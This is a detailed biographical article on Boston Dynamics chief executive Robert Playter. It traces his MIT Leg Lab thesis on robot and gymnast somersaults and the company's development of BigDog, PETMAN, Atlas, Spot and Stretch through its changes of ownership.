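# Robert Playter: from the MIT Leg Lab to chief executive of Boston Dynamics

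## College gymnastics and a somersaulting robot, 1981–1994

Robert Playter is an American engineer who spent about three decades at Boston Dynamics, which makes the humanoid robot Atlas and the four-legged robot Spot. He was its chief executive from autumn 2019 to February 2026. He began his career working on university robots that could barely keep their balance and went on to work on robots that companies buy and use. When he stepped down, the company credited him with turning a small research laboratory into a successful business, in a statement carried by The Robot Report.

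The best source for Playter's early years is a short biographical note at the front of *Passive Dynamics in the Control of Gymnastic Maneuvers* (Playter, 1995), the published version of his doctoral thesis. He spent the academic year 1981–82 at Odessa Junior College in west Texas, where he studied engineering science and competed in gymnastics. In 1982 he transferred to Ohio State University to major in aeronautical engineering. He won the horizontal-bar title of the Big Ten, a conference of mostly Midwestern universities, in 1983 and 1985, and became an All-American on the same apparatus in 1984. In 1985 his team won the top-division championship of the NCAA, which governs American college sport. Later profiles that call him a "national champion" are referring to this team title.

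Playter earned a bachelor's degree in 1986 and a master's at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1988, with work on automatic control theory, and returned to MIT in 1990 for a doctorate. The Org's *Robert Playter*, a page on a career-profile site, lists him as a research scientist at Honeywell FM&T, part of the engineering company Honeywell, for the two years in between. That profile is the only source for the job, which the thesis note does not mention.

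### The Leg Lab

Playter wanted a doctoral project that involved laboratory work. In a 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he recalled that a professor in the aeronautics department sent him to see Marc Raibert in the basement of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory. Raibert showed him a robot doing a somersault, and Playter, a former gymnast, was hooked.

Raibert ran the Leg Laboratory, or Leg Lab, which built robots that hop and run. He founded it at Carnegie Mellon University in 1981 and later moved it to MIT, where it operated from 1987. Raibert (1986) explained that legs are useful on a vehicle because they can use separate footholds, as a climber does on a ladder, whereas wheels need a continuous path of support and have to cross the worst of the ground.

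The Leg Lab's machines relied on dynamic balance, repeatedly starting to fall and catching themselves with the next step, whereas some early walking machines were designed to resist any tipping. Dynamic balance makes a robot harder to control but more capable. In their 1995 progress report to the US Office of Naval Research, *Dynamic Legged Locomotion in Robots and Animals*, Raibert, Playter and colleagues pointed out that such a robot can use footholds that are far apart and follow paths too narrow for a broad stance.

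Raibert began with the simplest case, a one-legged machine that bounced like a pogo stick. It hopped in 1982, and a version that could move freely across a floor followed in 1983. A trotting four-legged robot came in 1984 and a two-legged runner in 1985. All of them used variations on the same few control rules. While a foot is on the ground, the controller turns the hip to keep the body upright and adds energy to the bounce. While the robot is in the air, the controller places the foot for the next landing, and the foot's position sets the forward speed.

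Rules like these are feedback control, in which a computer measures the state of the machine and adjusts its commands. Open-loop control instead replays a prepared sequence of commands without measuring the result. It needs very little computation, but on its own it cannot correct an error. Playter was interested in whether the body's own mechanics could correct errors. Engineers use the term passive dynamic stability for a movement that tends to right itself through the mechanics of the moving parts, without sensing or calculation. General aviation aircraft commonly have it. Playter knew a version of the idea from gymnastics. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that good gymnasts put the body in a position from which its momentum carries it the right way.

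Somersaults suited the question well because a performer in the air can move their limbs but cannot change the path of their centre of mass or their total angular momentum (the amount of spin).

### Why a straight body tends to twist

Every rigid body has three principal axes, which are perpendicular lines through its centre of mass about which it can spin steadily. Each axis has its own moment of inertia, a measure of how hard it is to change the spin, which is larger when the mass lies farther from the axis. Spin about the axis with the greatest or least moment of inertia keeps its direction after a slight disturbance, but spin about the middle axis does not. Playter suggested trying this with a book held shut by a rubber band. The book spins cleanly about two of its axes, but about the middle one it keeps making half twists while it is in the air.

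The reason is that a small error about one axis produces a turning effect about another. Call the inertias about the three axes I₁, I₂ and I₃, and let the body spin at a rate Ω about axis 2. Playter took from a standard text two ratios that settle whether the spin is stable:

k₁ = (I₂ − I₃) / I₁  and  k₃ = (I₂ − I₁) / I₃

The spin keeps its direction if the product k₁k₃ is positive. Both ratios are positive if I₂ is the largest inertia and negative if it is the smallest, so the product is positive in either case. If I₂ lies between the other two, the ratios have opposite signs and any small error grows exponentially at the rate Ω√(−k₁k₃).

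A somersault turns the body about its side-to-side axis, axis 2. Axis 1 runs from front to back and axis 3 from head to toe. A tucked gymnast has the greatest inertia about axis 2, so a tucked somersault is stable without correction. In a layout somersault, with the body straight, the inertia about axis 2 falls between the other two, and the rotation is unstable. Playter calculated the layout's inertia ratios, k₁ = 0.65 and k₃ = −0.87, from body measurements of Carl Furrer, the 1982 world trampoline champion. With those ratios, an error grows tenfold in 3.1 radians of rotation, slightly less than half a somersault.

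Yet athletes perform layouts routinely. Yeadon, a biomechanics researcher, had filmed Furrer in a double layout and found that he rotated about the middle axis for nearly the whole flight without twisting, although a computer simulation of the same movement twisted. Yeadon proposed that athletes use feedback control, sensing the twist and correcting it with their arms. He calculated that they would have to respond within 0.28 of a somersault, or about 200 milliseconds. Playter looked for a solution that required less of the gymnast.

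### The tucked somersault and the 3D Biped

He began with the easier manoeuvre, on a real robot. The 3D Biped stood about a metre tall and weighed 31 kg. It had two telescoping legs with ball-and-socket hips, hydraulic actuators, and an air spring in each leg to make it bounce. Gyroscopes measured the body's orientation, and a cable supplied hydraulic, pneumatic and electrical power. It was the Leg Lab's first two-legged robot that could move and fall in any direction, and it later had a small part in the film *Rising Sun*.

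The robot ran up at about one metre per second, took a higher hop so as to land on both feet together, then pushed off with both legs while it pitched its body forward. After that it had to arrive at the ground at the right angle. In the notation of the thesis, slightly simplified, the condition is

Δθ / ω = (v + √(v² + 2g(h₀ − h₁))) / g

The left side is the time the body needs to turn through an angle Δθ at a rate ω. The right side is the time in the air, given the upward speed v at take-off, the heights h₀ and h₁ of the centre of mass at take-off and landing, and gravity g. If the two heights are equal, a take-off at 3.4 metres per second gives about 0.7 seconds of flight, so a turn of 350 degrees needs an average rate of about 500 degrees per second.

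To adjust the rate in mid-air, the robot changed the length of its legs, on the same principle by which a skater spins faster with the arms pulled in. Angular momentum stays constant, so

new rate = old rate × (old inertia / new inertia)

The 3D Biped's moment of inertia about the somersault axis was 1.22 kg m² with its legs fully retracted and 1.50 kg m² with them fully extended. Extending the legs therefore multiplies the somersault rate by 1.22/1.50, or 0.81, so a spin of 600 degrees per second would fall to about 488.

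Playter named the controller the tuck servo. In every control cycle, the computer estimated how long the robot had until touchdown and how long the robot would take to reach the intended angle at its current rate of rotation. It then searched for the leg length that would make the two times equal. Because the computer repeated the calculation with fresh measurements, small errors in its figures for mass and inertia had little effect.

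Errors in the predicted landing time had a larger effect. The robot had no sensor for its height or vertical speed while airborne, so it relied on estimates from take-off. At 500 degrees per second, a timing error of a twentieth of a second changes the robot's angle at landing by 25 degrees. To compensate, Playter had the robot swing its legs back early in the flight and sweep them forward near the expected landing, which kept its feet in a usable position for a short time before and after that moment.

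The robot did not correct sideways tilt or twist in flight; Playter relied on mechanics instead. A wide stance with both feet down at once kept these errors small at take-off, and spinning about the axis of greatest inertia kept them from growing.

In one flight that he recorded in detail, the tuck servo took over when the robot was turning at 606 degrees per second and heading for an over-rotation of 84 degrees. The legs extended fully and the rate fell to 463 degrees per second, 76% of the starting rate. This was a bigger drop than expected from the inertia figures, and Playter did not comment on the difference. The robot landed 0.08 seconds early, at 325 degrees instead of the intended 350. It leaned back and lost forward speed, then recovered over the next few steps.

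On its best day, the robot made ten attempts and regained a steady run after seven. It managed six steps after another attempt and fell in the remaining two. Before one of the falls, the computer's estimate of the upward take-off speed was off by 7.4%, the largest such error of the day, but another attempt succeeded despite a 4.3% error.

The host of the Lex Fridman Podcast introduced this as "the world's first 3D robotic somersault". The "3D" matters because Jessica Hodgins and Raibert had already programmed a planar two-legged robot, which could move only within a single vertical plane, to do flips in 1986. It landed and ran on in 90% of trials, a better rate than the 3D Biped's. The Leg Lab's list of milestones, printed by Raibert and colleagues, dates the 3D Biped's somersault to 1992, so the robot that Playter saw on his first visit must have been an earlier machine, very probably the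 planar one. Playter's contribution was a somersault by a robot that could also tip sideways and twist. The 3D Biped also ran less regularly than the planar robot, which made replaying a pattern of commands riskier, so he tried feedback in flight. He left open whether the robot needed it, since open-loop control with active placement of the feet might have been enough.

### The doll with sprung arms

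For the layout somersault, in which a rigid body tends to twist, Playter removed the computer. He first analysed a three-part model of the human body, with a rigid piece for the trunk, head and legs, and two arms that could swing up and down at the shoulder against a spring. He calculated that with the right spring, the arms would limit the twist by themselves.

If the body starts to twist while it somersaults, the two rotations together produce a gyroscopic force that pushes one arm up and the other down. The body's principal axes depend on where its mass is, so they tilt with the arms, in the direction that reduces the original error. The rate of twist depends on how far the axes have tilted away from the somersault axis, so the twist slows, stops and reverses. The arms then swing the other way, and tilt and twist keep oscillating around zero without growing uncontrollably.

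The stiffness of the shoulder matters because a second force acts on the arms. When they leave their rest position, the centrifugal force of the somersault drives them farther out of line. A spring that just cancels this force leaves the arms free to follow the gyroscopic one. Playter expressed the stiffness as a pure number,

K = k / (Ω² × I)

where k is the stiffness of the shoulder spring, Ω the somersault rate and I the inertia of the arm about the shoulder. With the arms straight out to the sides, the best value is close to 1, and the arms then oscillate at the same frequency as the body somersaults.

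Playter could show only neutral stability, which means that errors stay bounded but do not die away. Friction at the shoulder made the model unstable. Without friction, two simulations that each started with a tiny tilt kept going for 2,000 simulated seconds, or more than 2,750 somersaults, before he stopped them.

To test whether a physical body would do the same, he built a wooden doll fifteen inches tall, with steel arms on ball bearings and springs at the shoulders. It had no motor, sensor or computer. A spring-driven clamp swung it around a horizontal bar and released it, like a gymnast dismounting. The 4.3-metre laboratory ceiling allowed about three and a half somersaults before a colleague caught the doll.

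Playter tested the doll with five different shoulder springs and with its arms rigidly fixed, launching it twenty times in each condition. From video, he counted the somersaults it completed before making a quarter twist. With the best spring, at K = 0.82, 18 of the 20 flights ended without a quarter twist. With fixed arms, the doll made a quarter twist in every flight, after about one somersault. The stiffest spring also failed to prevent the twist in any flight, while the softer springs made the doll erratic but sometimes successful. The theory had predicted a workable range for the doll of roughly 0.7 to 1.4, which included the best result.

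This is strong evidence that the mechanism is physically real, since the fixed-arm launches used the same doll and launcher. It is weaker evidence about people, because the doll's arms were heavier in proportion to its body than a person's, which made it somewhat easier to stabilise. Its shoulders also turned on bearings with steel springs, unlike human shoulders.

"I came into the lab thinking that athletes have these great skills," Playter said in MIT News' *Aerobatics, running--skill or simple physics?* in February 1995, adding that his time there had tempered that belief. The article went further and presented the work as showing that an athlete in such a manoeuvre only exploits the forces at hand. In his thesis, Playter wrote more cautiously that his results showed passive stability to be a workable strategy but could neither prove nor disprove that gymnasts use it.

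Playter also saw that it would be hard to tell which method gymnasts use. Yeadon's active method and his own passive one both correct the twist by tilting the arms, so a gymnast on film could be using either. Electrical recordings from the muscles might not distinguish them, because a replayed movement and an active correction can look alike. Playter proposed measuring whether athletes' limbs are about as springy as the passive theory requires, but even a good match would only make that theory more plausible.

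### The twisting somersault

The thesis's least finished results concern somersaults with deliberate twists. Playter simulated a gymnast with thirteen joint movements performing a front somersault with one and a half twists. He compared two ways of repeating the trick from memory. In the first, the gymnast forced every joint through the same prescribed angles. In the second, the gymnast replayed the joint torques (turning forces) of a good performance, and springs and dampers at the joints let the limbs yield when conditions changed.

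He then started the somersault from slightly wrong positions, up to 0.1 radian (about 6 degrees) off in tilt and twist. With prescribed angles, only a narrow band of these starts avoided a poor landing. With well-tuned springs, nearly half ended close to the intended position. Stiffer and softer joints both did worse. The simulation ran in weightlessness, and Playter judged the best stiffness by eye from plots. He called the results preliminary and wrote that the model had too many moving parts for him to tell which effects mattered.

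The 3D Biped never managed a twisting somersault. Its body was short and wide compared with a person's, so it needed far more tilt to start a twist and would have to lie on its side in mid-flight. When the real robot reached that position in laboratory trials, it damaged its gyroscopes. Playter solved the problem in simulation by placing a 4 kg weight 0.8 metres above the hips, which brought the robot's inertia closer to a human's. He also gave the simulated robot stronger actuators than the real machine had. It did a front somersault with a half twist, landed facing backwards and kept running. With the weight attached, the real robot lacked the power to jump high enough or spin fast enough.

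Playter completed his doctorate in 1994 and stayed in the Leg Lab as a postdoctoral researcher. By then Raibert also had a company, Boston Dynamics, which was adapting the lab's robot-control software to animate on-screen characters, as MIT News reported.

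## Engineering and operations at Boston Dynamics, 1994–2019

Boston Dynamics did not build robots when Playter joined it. Raibert founded the company in 1992 as an MIT spin-off and remained a professor at the university until 1995, according to *Marc Raibert*, a biographical page from MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines. He planned to find other uses for the Leg Lab's simulation software, starting with animation. An animator could set a character's running speed and direction, and the software would work out the movement of each limb, MIT News explained in 1995.

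Playter's start date is slightly uncertain. The Org and a photo caption credited to Boston Dynamics in *Boston Dynamics CEO Robert Playter steps down* (Wessling, 2026) both give 1994. But Playter co-wrote a Leg Lab progress report with Raibert and colleagues in January 1995, and MIT News still called him a postdoctoral researcher that February. The dates are compatible if he worked in both places for a while. Raibert has said that his own time at MIT overlapped with the company's first few years, and *The Story Of Boston Dynamics* (Bartneck, 2022), a podcast history, dates the company's full separation from the university to 1995. Playter most likely joined the company in 1994 and left the lab some time in 1995.

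### Simulation software and a trainer for surgeons

Playter led the development of Digital Biomechanics, the company's physics-based simulation software, which calculates movement from a body's masses, joints and forces. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the tools had their roots at MIT and that the company tried to sell them, without much success.

The hard part was simulating contact with the ground. A foot in the air follows simple equations, but when it lands, the ground suddenly pushes back, and the foot may grip or slip. Playter said that commercial packages handled such events poorly, so his company concentrated on them. The program also had to run fast, because developers would otherwise have to wait for results.

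In the late 1990s, Boston Dynamics built a simulator on which surgeons practised stitching tubes such as blood vessels, as Raibert described in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Marc Raibert*. The user looked down into a mirror that showed a computer-generated body and held real tools attached to force-feedback devices, so that the tissue seemed to resist. The software deducted points for tearing tissue or touching it in the wrong place. At a surgical trade show, surgeons kept coming back to beat each other's scores.

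Surgeons did not want to pay for it, however, and thought the company should pay them for their expertise. The firm of 12 to 15 people had no outside investors and no way to market to hospitals. Raibert recalled that he and "Rob", almost certainly Playter, looked at this product and a second simulator for knee surgery, decided that neither would work as a business, and ended the project. This is one of the few decisions from the period that a source attributes to Playter by name.

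Work for Sony brought the company back to robots. Boston Dynamics engineers replaced the legs of Aibo, Sony's small robot dog, with their own so that it could run. They also wrote programming tools for a small Sony humanoid. Raibert credited the Sony work with having "got us back where we belonged", although he found the running Aibo unimpressive on video because something so small only seemed to scamper.

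### BigDog

The first complete robot came from a contract with the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which Playter dated to about 2003. According to Raibert, DARPA received 42 proposals for the programme and funded three, including BigDog and a climbing robot. The US Marine Corps and the Army later added money. *BigDog* (Playter, Buehler and Raibert, 2006) describes the aim as a "mechanical mule", a robot that could carry loads outdoors over ground too rough for vehicles.

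After a decade of writing software, the company had about a year to build BigDog. Unlike the Leg Lab's tethered robots, whose computer had filled a room, BigDog had to carry all its equipment. To save weight, the engineers used light two-stroke go-kart engines in early versions, generally without mufflers. The engine drove a pump that supplied pressurized oil to cylinders in the legs, and the robot also carried radiators to cool the system. Playter admitted that the earliest versions "didn't work very well".

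Raibert, Blankespoor and colleagues, in *BigDog, the Rough-Terrain Quadruped Robot* (2008), a paper that Playter co-wrote, explained how a later version kept its balance. It usually trotted, lifting diagonally opposite legs in pairs, and relied on dynamic balance as the Leg Lab's machines had. The onboard computer repeated several steps:

1. It estimated how fast the body was moving sideways, using inertial sensors and the measured movement of whichever legs were on the ground.
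2. It chose where to put the next feet, allowing for the tilt of the body and the slope of the ground.
3. It spread the weight as evenly as possible over the standing legs and steered the force from each foot towards the hip. A force that passes through a joint has no turning effect on it, so the actuators had less work to do.
4. It made the legs yield like springs on uneven ground, and leaned the body forwards when climbing and backwards when descending.

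BigDog could cross rocks without vision because sensors in its joints detected when a foot had touched something. An operator steered it by radio, setting only the direction and speed. The engineers had also fitted stereo cameras and a laser scanner, and in limited trials the robot used the scanner to follow a person across open ground.

The two papers show how the robot developed:

| | Playter and colleagues, 2006 | Raibert and colleagues, 2008 |
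|---|---|---|
| Weight | about 90 kg | about 109 kg |
| Speed | trot up to 1.8 m/s | trot 1.6 m/s, running trot 2 m/s, briefly above 3.1 m/s when bounding |
| Load | more than 50 kg | 154 kg on flat ground, typically 50 kg |
| Slopes | 25 and 35 degrees | 35 degrees on a loose surface |
| Endurance | tens of hours in total since autumn 2004 | 10 km in 2.5 hours without a stop |

BigDog could carry 154 kg, but the engineers normally loaded it with about a third of that. On the long hike it averaged 4 km/h, an ordinary walking pace. In simulation the robot climbed rocky slopes of up to 60 degrees, but the real one lacked the grip for very steep climbs. It was as loud as a motorcycle and could not get up after a fall. The team was still working towards an average of 20 hours between failures.

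Loose rock was the hardest surface for BigDog because its feet were small and pointed, and a stone could roll as the robot put its weight on it. Playter recalled that the engineers built rock piles in the car park and carried boxes of rocks into the laboratory to practise on. DARPA tested BigDog on a hiking trail at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia, where the robot needed a highly skilled operator. Raibert said that years later a complete amateur could steer an electric successor up and down the same trail on the first attempt.

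How much of BigDog was Playter's own work is unclear. He was in charge of engineering, but no source credits him with a particular part of the design or control system. He was the first author of the 2006 paper and the fourth on the 2008 one, which thanks 23 other team members by name, but neither paper describes each person's contribution. Raibert singled out Martin Buehler, a professor hired from McGill University in Montreal, as "incredibly important" for getting the robot out of the laboratory and into the mud.

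BigDog led to more military contracts. LS3, an 800-pound (360 kg) robot, was designed to carry 400 pounds (180 kg), and Cheetah to test how fast a legged robot could run. Playter said that these projects taught the company general design rules that let its engineers choose the leg length and load for each new robot.

### PETMAN and the problem of the straight leg

The Army wanted a different kind of machine, one that could test whether protective suits keep out chemical weapons while the wearer is moving. Testers cannot expose people to real nerve agents. Older test mannequins could make only a few movements and needed a frame to hold them up, according to Nanowerk's *DARPA reveals their most human-like robot yet*. The proposed Protection Ensemble Test Mannequin, or PETMAN, would walk, bend and exercise inside the suit without support, and would also sweat and control its temperature.

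A National Research Council committee that had examined the plan for the Defense Department concluded in *Soldier Protective Clothing and Equipment* (2008) that most of the specification's requirements were technically achievable individually, but not all together. Boston Dynamics began its humanoid work the same year, according to *The PETMAN and Atlas Robots at Boston Dynamics* (Nelson, Saunders and Playter, 2019).

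By April 2010 the company had a PETMAN prototype that looked like a box on legs. Edwards (2010) reported in *PETMAN robot to closely simulate soldiers* that it walked heel-to-toe at up to 4.4 mph (7 km/h) on a treadmill and kept its balance when pushed. The finished robot weighed about 80 kg and stood just under six feet tall, the build of an average man. It received hydraulic power through a tether, as New Atlas noted, so unlike BigDog, it did not have to carry an engine. Army Technology put the development cost at $26.3 million. The company delivered PETMAN to the Army's test facility, where it went through validation.

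PETMAN's walking software grew out of BigDog's, but a human shape is harder to balance. BigDog had a heavy, rigid body and light legs, so swinging a leg barely disturbed the rest of it. A humanoid has heavy legs and a large upper body, so each swing disturbs the whole robot. The robot also cannot push itself in any direction, because the only outside forces on it apart from gravity come through its feet and depend on where the feet are. Engineers call such a machine underactuated. Nelson and colleagues also experimented with using angular momentum for balance, much as a person on a narrow beam swings their arms.

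The Army wanted PETMAN to move naturally because the way a person walks affects where a suit creases and gapes. Playter said natural movement was "surprisingly hard". People land on the heel with the leg almost straight, bend the knee as it takes the weight, then roll forward onto the toes. The PETMAN prototype managed the heel strike but had trouble landing on a fully extended leg.

One reason is what mathematicians call a singularity, a position at which the usual equations break down. Take a simple leg whose thigh and shin both have length L, with the knee bent by an angle φ from straight. The distance r from hip to ankle is

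r = 2L cos(φ/2)

and it changes at the rate

rate of change of r = −L sin(φ/2) × rate of change of φ

When the leg is straight, φ and the sine are both zero, and turning the knee does not change the leg's length at that instant. Close to that position, even a small change in length requires a very fast knee movement. At a bend of 10 degrees, the knee has to turn nearly six times as fast as at 60 degrees to change the leg's length at the same rate. A controller that calculates the knee movement from the required foot movement therefore divides by a number close to zero. The same factor links the turning force at the knee to the push along the leg, so the force calculations have the same problem. A robot can avoid this by walking with its knees bent, but then it does not walk like a person.

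The other reason was the limited computing power of the time. To calculate fast enough, the engineers replaced the complicated body with a simplified model, and Playter said that such models sometimes left out the straight leg. Later computers could handle the full physics of the robot. Playter did not see the walk he had wanted until about 2022, some 14 years after the prototype, when the Atlas team got it as a by-product of a new way of developing the controls. In his own later interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Raibert said that Atlas still did not walk as gracefully as a person, although its running might be close.

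### The hydraulic Atlas

PETMAN evolved into three versions of Atlas, a general-purpose humanoid. Nelson and colleagues programmed the robots in this series to walk at human speed, cross fields of rocks and climb stairs. According to Dittmar, in *Firefighting Technology*, the first Atlas had 28 hydraulic joints, stereo cameras and a laser range finder, and drew its power through a cable.

DARPA ordered Atlas for the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest that ended in 2015. Robots had to drive a vehicle and get out, open a door, shut a valve, cut a hole with a tool and cross rough ground, sometimes without contact with their operators. Boston Dynamics built about ten Atlas robots for the contest and supplied basic software, but did not compete. DARPA gave the robots to teams that had proved they could program them. Most of the robots fell, many repeatedly. Playter remembered one that reached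 for a door handle, missed it, turned its hand anyway and tipped over because its program relied on resistance from the door. He found the contest humbling, since a person could have done the tasks easily.

Playter's first career, as a gymnast, was briefly useful when later versions of Atlas began to perform acrobatics. When the team first attempted a backflip, its engineers adjusted the swing of the arms and legs by trial and error, and he suggested changes of technique. They soon stopped needing his advice and turned to model predictive control, in which the computer repeatedly simulates the next second or two of movement, compares possible adjustments and acts on the best one. If the robot takes off badly, it can correct itself in the air. With this method Atlas performed a front somersault with a half twist, which Playter had achieved only in simulation for his doctorate.

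Playter is most closely associated with the humanoid robots. Lex Fridman introduced him as the leader of their development, while Raibert said that he himself was "not an enthusiast" for humanoids at first, because he cared about what a robot could do, not what it looked like. Playter led the programme but did not design the robots alone. *PETMAN* (Nelson, Saunders and colleagues, 2012) lists him eighth of nine authors, and he credited the Atlas team with the robot's natural walk.

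### Google, SoftBank and the move into management

Playter said that he never set out to run the company. He took on whatever needed doing, which in a firm full of strong engineers was often management, finding new business or hiring. For about 20 years he was the main person hiring at Boston Dynamics. Every applicant, whether an engineer, a technician or an administrative assistant, had to present something they had worked on, and the staff asked probing questions to find out whether the applicant had really done the work. He later learned that Google preferred to set everyone the same programming problems. He thought this made candidates easier to compare but revealed less about them.

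The Org gives the following dates for his posts:

- vice president of engineering at Boston Dynamics, 1994–2012
- director at Google, December 2013 to February 2018
- chief operating officer of Boston Dynamics, from February 2018

Other sources support the outline but not every date. Edwards quoted Playter as vice president of engineering in 2010, and Wessling confirmed that he was chief operating officer before he became chief executive. His Google post began in the month Google bought Boston Dynamics. His title between 2012 and that purchase is unclear.

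Boston Dynamics was sold to Google partly because it depended on military money. Playter said that he and his colleagues expected the government to cut spending on robotics and looked for an owner who would keep investing. According to Bartneck's podcast, Google bought eight other robotics companies in the same half-year and put Andy Rubin, a co-founder of Android, in charge of them. Google did not want to be a military contractor, so Boston Dynamics lost its military funding. Rubin left in October 2014. His eventual successor, Jonathan Rosenberg, objected to spending more than 30% of the division's resources on work that might take ten years to reach the market. Boston Dynamics was reportedly costing Google about $50 million a year.

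Google co-founder Larry Page pressed the company to think about products. Playter recalled that Page wanted something people would use every day at home and suggested making the robots very cheap. Playter and his colleagues disagreed, because a household robot would have to sell for a few thousand dollars and theirs cost hundreds of thousands to build. They also believed that poor hardware would hide the problems they were trying to study. They thought factories were a better market, because a business can justify an expensive machine that keeps production running.

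The two sides did agree on a smaller robot, which became Spot. Raibert said that Page asked for a robot of about 60 pounds (27 kg) that would be less intimidating in a house, and that he agreed. Playter said a four-legged robot was the logical choice because the company had the most experience with them, and that it clearly had to be smaller and do without a petrol engine. The accounts are compatible, but Playter also dated Spot's beginnings to "around 2012 or so", before Google owned the company, which is too early if Page's request started the project.

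SoftBank, a Japanese technology group, agreed to buy Boston Dynamics in 2017. Speakers on Bartneck's podcast gave three different prices, ranging from $165 million to $188 million. In PwC's *Boston Dynamics wants to change the world with its state-of-the-art robots*, Playter called the Google purchase the "initial catalyst" for the move to products and said that SoftBank's made the company "even more focused" on releasing them. The timing supports his account, since Boston Dynamics sold no commercial robot under Google but began selling Spot to selected customers in 2019, less than two years after SoftBank's purchase. However, the engineers had already done much of the work of turning a large hydraulic machine into a small electric one with Google's funding.

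As chief operating officer, Playter also took the company into warehouse automation. He led the development of Handle, a wheeled robot for moving boxes, and the acquisition of Pick, a computer-vision system that used deep learning.

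## Chief executive: the first commercial robots and the pledge not to arm them, 2019–2023

Raibert handed Boston Dynamics over to Playter as the company began supplying its first robot to businesses. In a message that Wessling quoted in 2026, Raibert recalled that the company had to turn from pure research towards commerce and that "Rob was the person for the job". He asked whether Playter wanted to take over, and then stepped down.

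Playter's farewell email dates the change to the fall of 2019, and in VentureBeat's *Boston Dynamics CEO talks profitability and the company's next robots* (2020) he gave the month as November. Some accounts, including Szkutak (2026), in *Boston Dynamics CEO Robert Playter steps down after 30 years*, give 2020, probably because the company did not announce the change publicly until that January. The Verge's *Robot maker Boston Dynamics replaces CEO*, reporting the announcement, described Raibert as chief executive "until late last year". Raibert became chairman and went on to lead a research institute funded by Hyundai, where he could work on long-term problems without having to sell the results.

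### Spot looks for a market

Boston Dynamics released Spot without knowing who would need it. "We weren't sure what industries it could be a good fit for," Playter said in the 2023 interview with PwC. The robot had rails and ports for extra equipment, and customers could write their own software for it. The company supplied Spot to selected customers under an early-adopter programme and watched how they used it.

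Many of these customers wanted to attach a sensor, such as a thermal camera, an acoustic sensor or a camera that could read a dial. They were using Spot to inspect industrial equipment, a market that Playter said the company had not considered. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a factory can lose a million dollars a day if a vacuum pump fails and stops a production line, so a robot that finds the fault early can justify a high price.

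Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian electricity company, found another use for Spot: disconnecting high-voltage equipment, a job in which electricity can jump across the gap and kill a worker. The company operated a Spot with an arm by remote control to lift a guard, press a button and unscrew the connection, without help from Boston Dynamics. Playter guessed that the first attempt took about an hour. His engineers then bought the same equipment for their laboratory and automated the steps, so that an operator could point out the parts on a tablet and leave the movements to the robot.

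In June 2020 Boston Dynamics put Spot on open sale in the United States for $74,500. That September, Playter told VentureBeat that the first 120 robots had taken about seven months to sell or lease, and the next 120 half as long. Those figures imply that the programme began in autumn 2019, which fits The Verge's account better than Playter's later recollection that sales began in early 2019.

Sales grew steadily but more slowly than Raibert had hoped. In November 2019 he planned to build 1,000 Spots by the middle of 2020, according to VentureBeat's *Boston Dynamics CEO on the company's top 3 robots*. The company had 100 in use in January 2020 and had sold or leased about 250 by September. Michael Perry, its vice president for business development, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Boston Dynamics Will Continue to Be Boston Dynamics* that it had deployed 400 by December. In 2023 Playter put the total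 at more than 1,000.

He did not yet call Spot a success, telling PwC that it "has a ways to go yet". Many buyers were innovation teams that experimented with a few robots, and he wanted single customers to use tens or hundreds. On the podcast he said that a robot company has to sell thousands of machines, because one that sells only hundreds will fail. In 2020 he had forecast that Boston Dynamics would start bringing in more cash than it spent in 2023 or 2024. By 2023 he was still talking about profit as something in the future.

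### Hyundai buys the company

Boston Dynamics was unprofitable and needed an owner who could wait for profits. On 11 December 2020, SoftBank agreed to sell control of the company to Hyundai Motor Group, the South Korean carmaker (SoftBank, 2020). The sale closed on 21 June 2021 (Boston Dynamics, 2021). Hyundai took 80% and SoftBank kept 20%, in a deal that valued the whole company at $1.1 billion, about six times the highest price reported for SoftBank's purchase in 2017. The companies did not publish what Hyundai paid, but 80% of the valuation is $880 million.

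Lee, in *Hyundai Motor Completes Acquisition of Global Robotics Company 'Boston Dynamics'*, listed four owners of the Hyundai stake: Hyundai Motor with 30% of Boston Dynamics, its affiliates Hyundai Mobis with 20% and Hyundai Glovis with 10%, and the group's chairman, Chung Euisun, with 20%. Playter said Hyundai's manufacturing experience and worldwide sales network were particularly valuable. Google and SoftBank had paid for development, but neither was a carmaker.

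### From one working robot to thousands

Boston Dynamics grew from about 100 employees to 700 within a few years. Playter had to hire people who were not researchers, and he told PwC that this was one of his biggest challenges. He brought in executives for sales, marketing, personnel and finance, while the engineering managers still came from research. By September 2020 the Spot team had 100 to 110 people. The team for Atlas, the company's most famous robot, was a fifth of that size.

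Researchers, some of whom had been there for decades, were used to getting one robot to work well enough for a demonstration. Now they had to meet deadlines and deal with reliability, cost and customer support. The newcomers were used to moving faster, but they had to build departments such as sales and customer service, which did not exist yet. Playter expected everyone to be "uneasy in this in-between space", slower than a product company and faster than a research company. He also said that many of the older engineers were glad to see years of development end in something a customer could use. This is a chief executive's account of his own reorganisation, although he had also said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that few people left the company.

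Making the robots reliable required work that the researchers had not done before. The company kept a fleet of Spots running around the clock. Every week they walked about 1,000 miles (1,600 km) and ran for a total of about 1,500 hours, as much as nine robots running nonstop. Some faults appear only after thousands of hours, so a single robot might run for months before one appeared. When engineers found a fault, they changed the design and tested again, because a change can introduce new faults.

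Constant redesign also led Boston Dynamics to assemble its robots itself, in a factory a mile from its offices in Waltham, Massachusetts. An outside manufacturer needs a settled design, and Playter said it was hard to "keep moving the goalposts" for one. The company's engineers learned to cast metal parts that they had previously cut from solid blocks, and to use moulded plastic.

### Stretch and the question of jobs

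For the second product, the company started with the market. Playter cited an estimate that the world ships a trillion cardboard boxes a year, and people still move most of them by hand. The first candidate was Handle, the warehouse robot he had championed as chief operating officer. It balanced on two wheels and swung a heavy counterweight like a tail while its arm worked. Playter thought it moved more gracefully than anything else the company had built, but it picked up boxes too slowly.

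Stretch, the redesigned robot, has one large arm on a wheeled base that can roll in any direction. The weight of a big battery in the base keeps the robot steady while the arm moves a 50-pound (23 kg) box, so it does not need dynamic balance. Playter said that building a robot without dynamic balance was a challenge in itself for engineers who had spent their careers working on it. He called the choice a hard-nosed business decision.

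Boston Dynamics unveiled Stretch in 2021 and delivered the first units to customers in January 2023. By then the company had agreements for hundreds of the robots, whereas it had sold Spot a few at a time. Playter had never seen so much interest in one of the company's robots, but he still expected it to take three years for sales to grow large.

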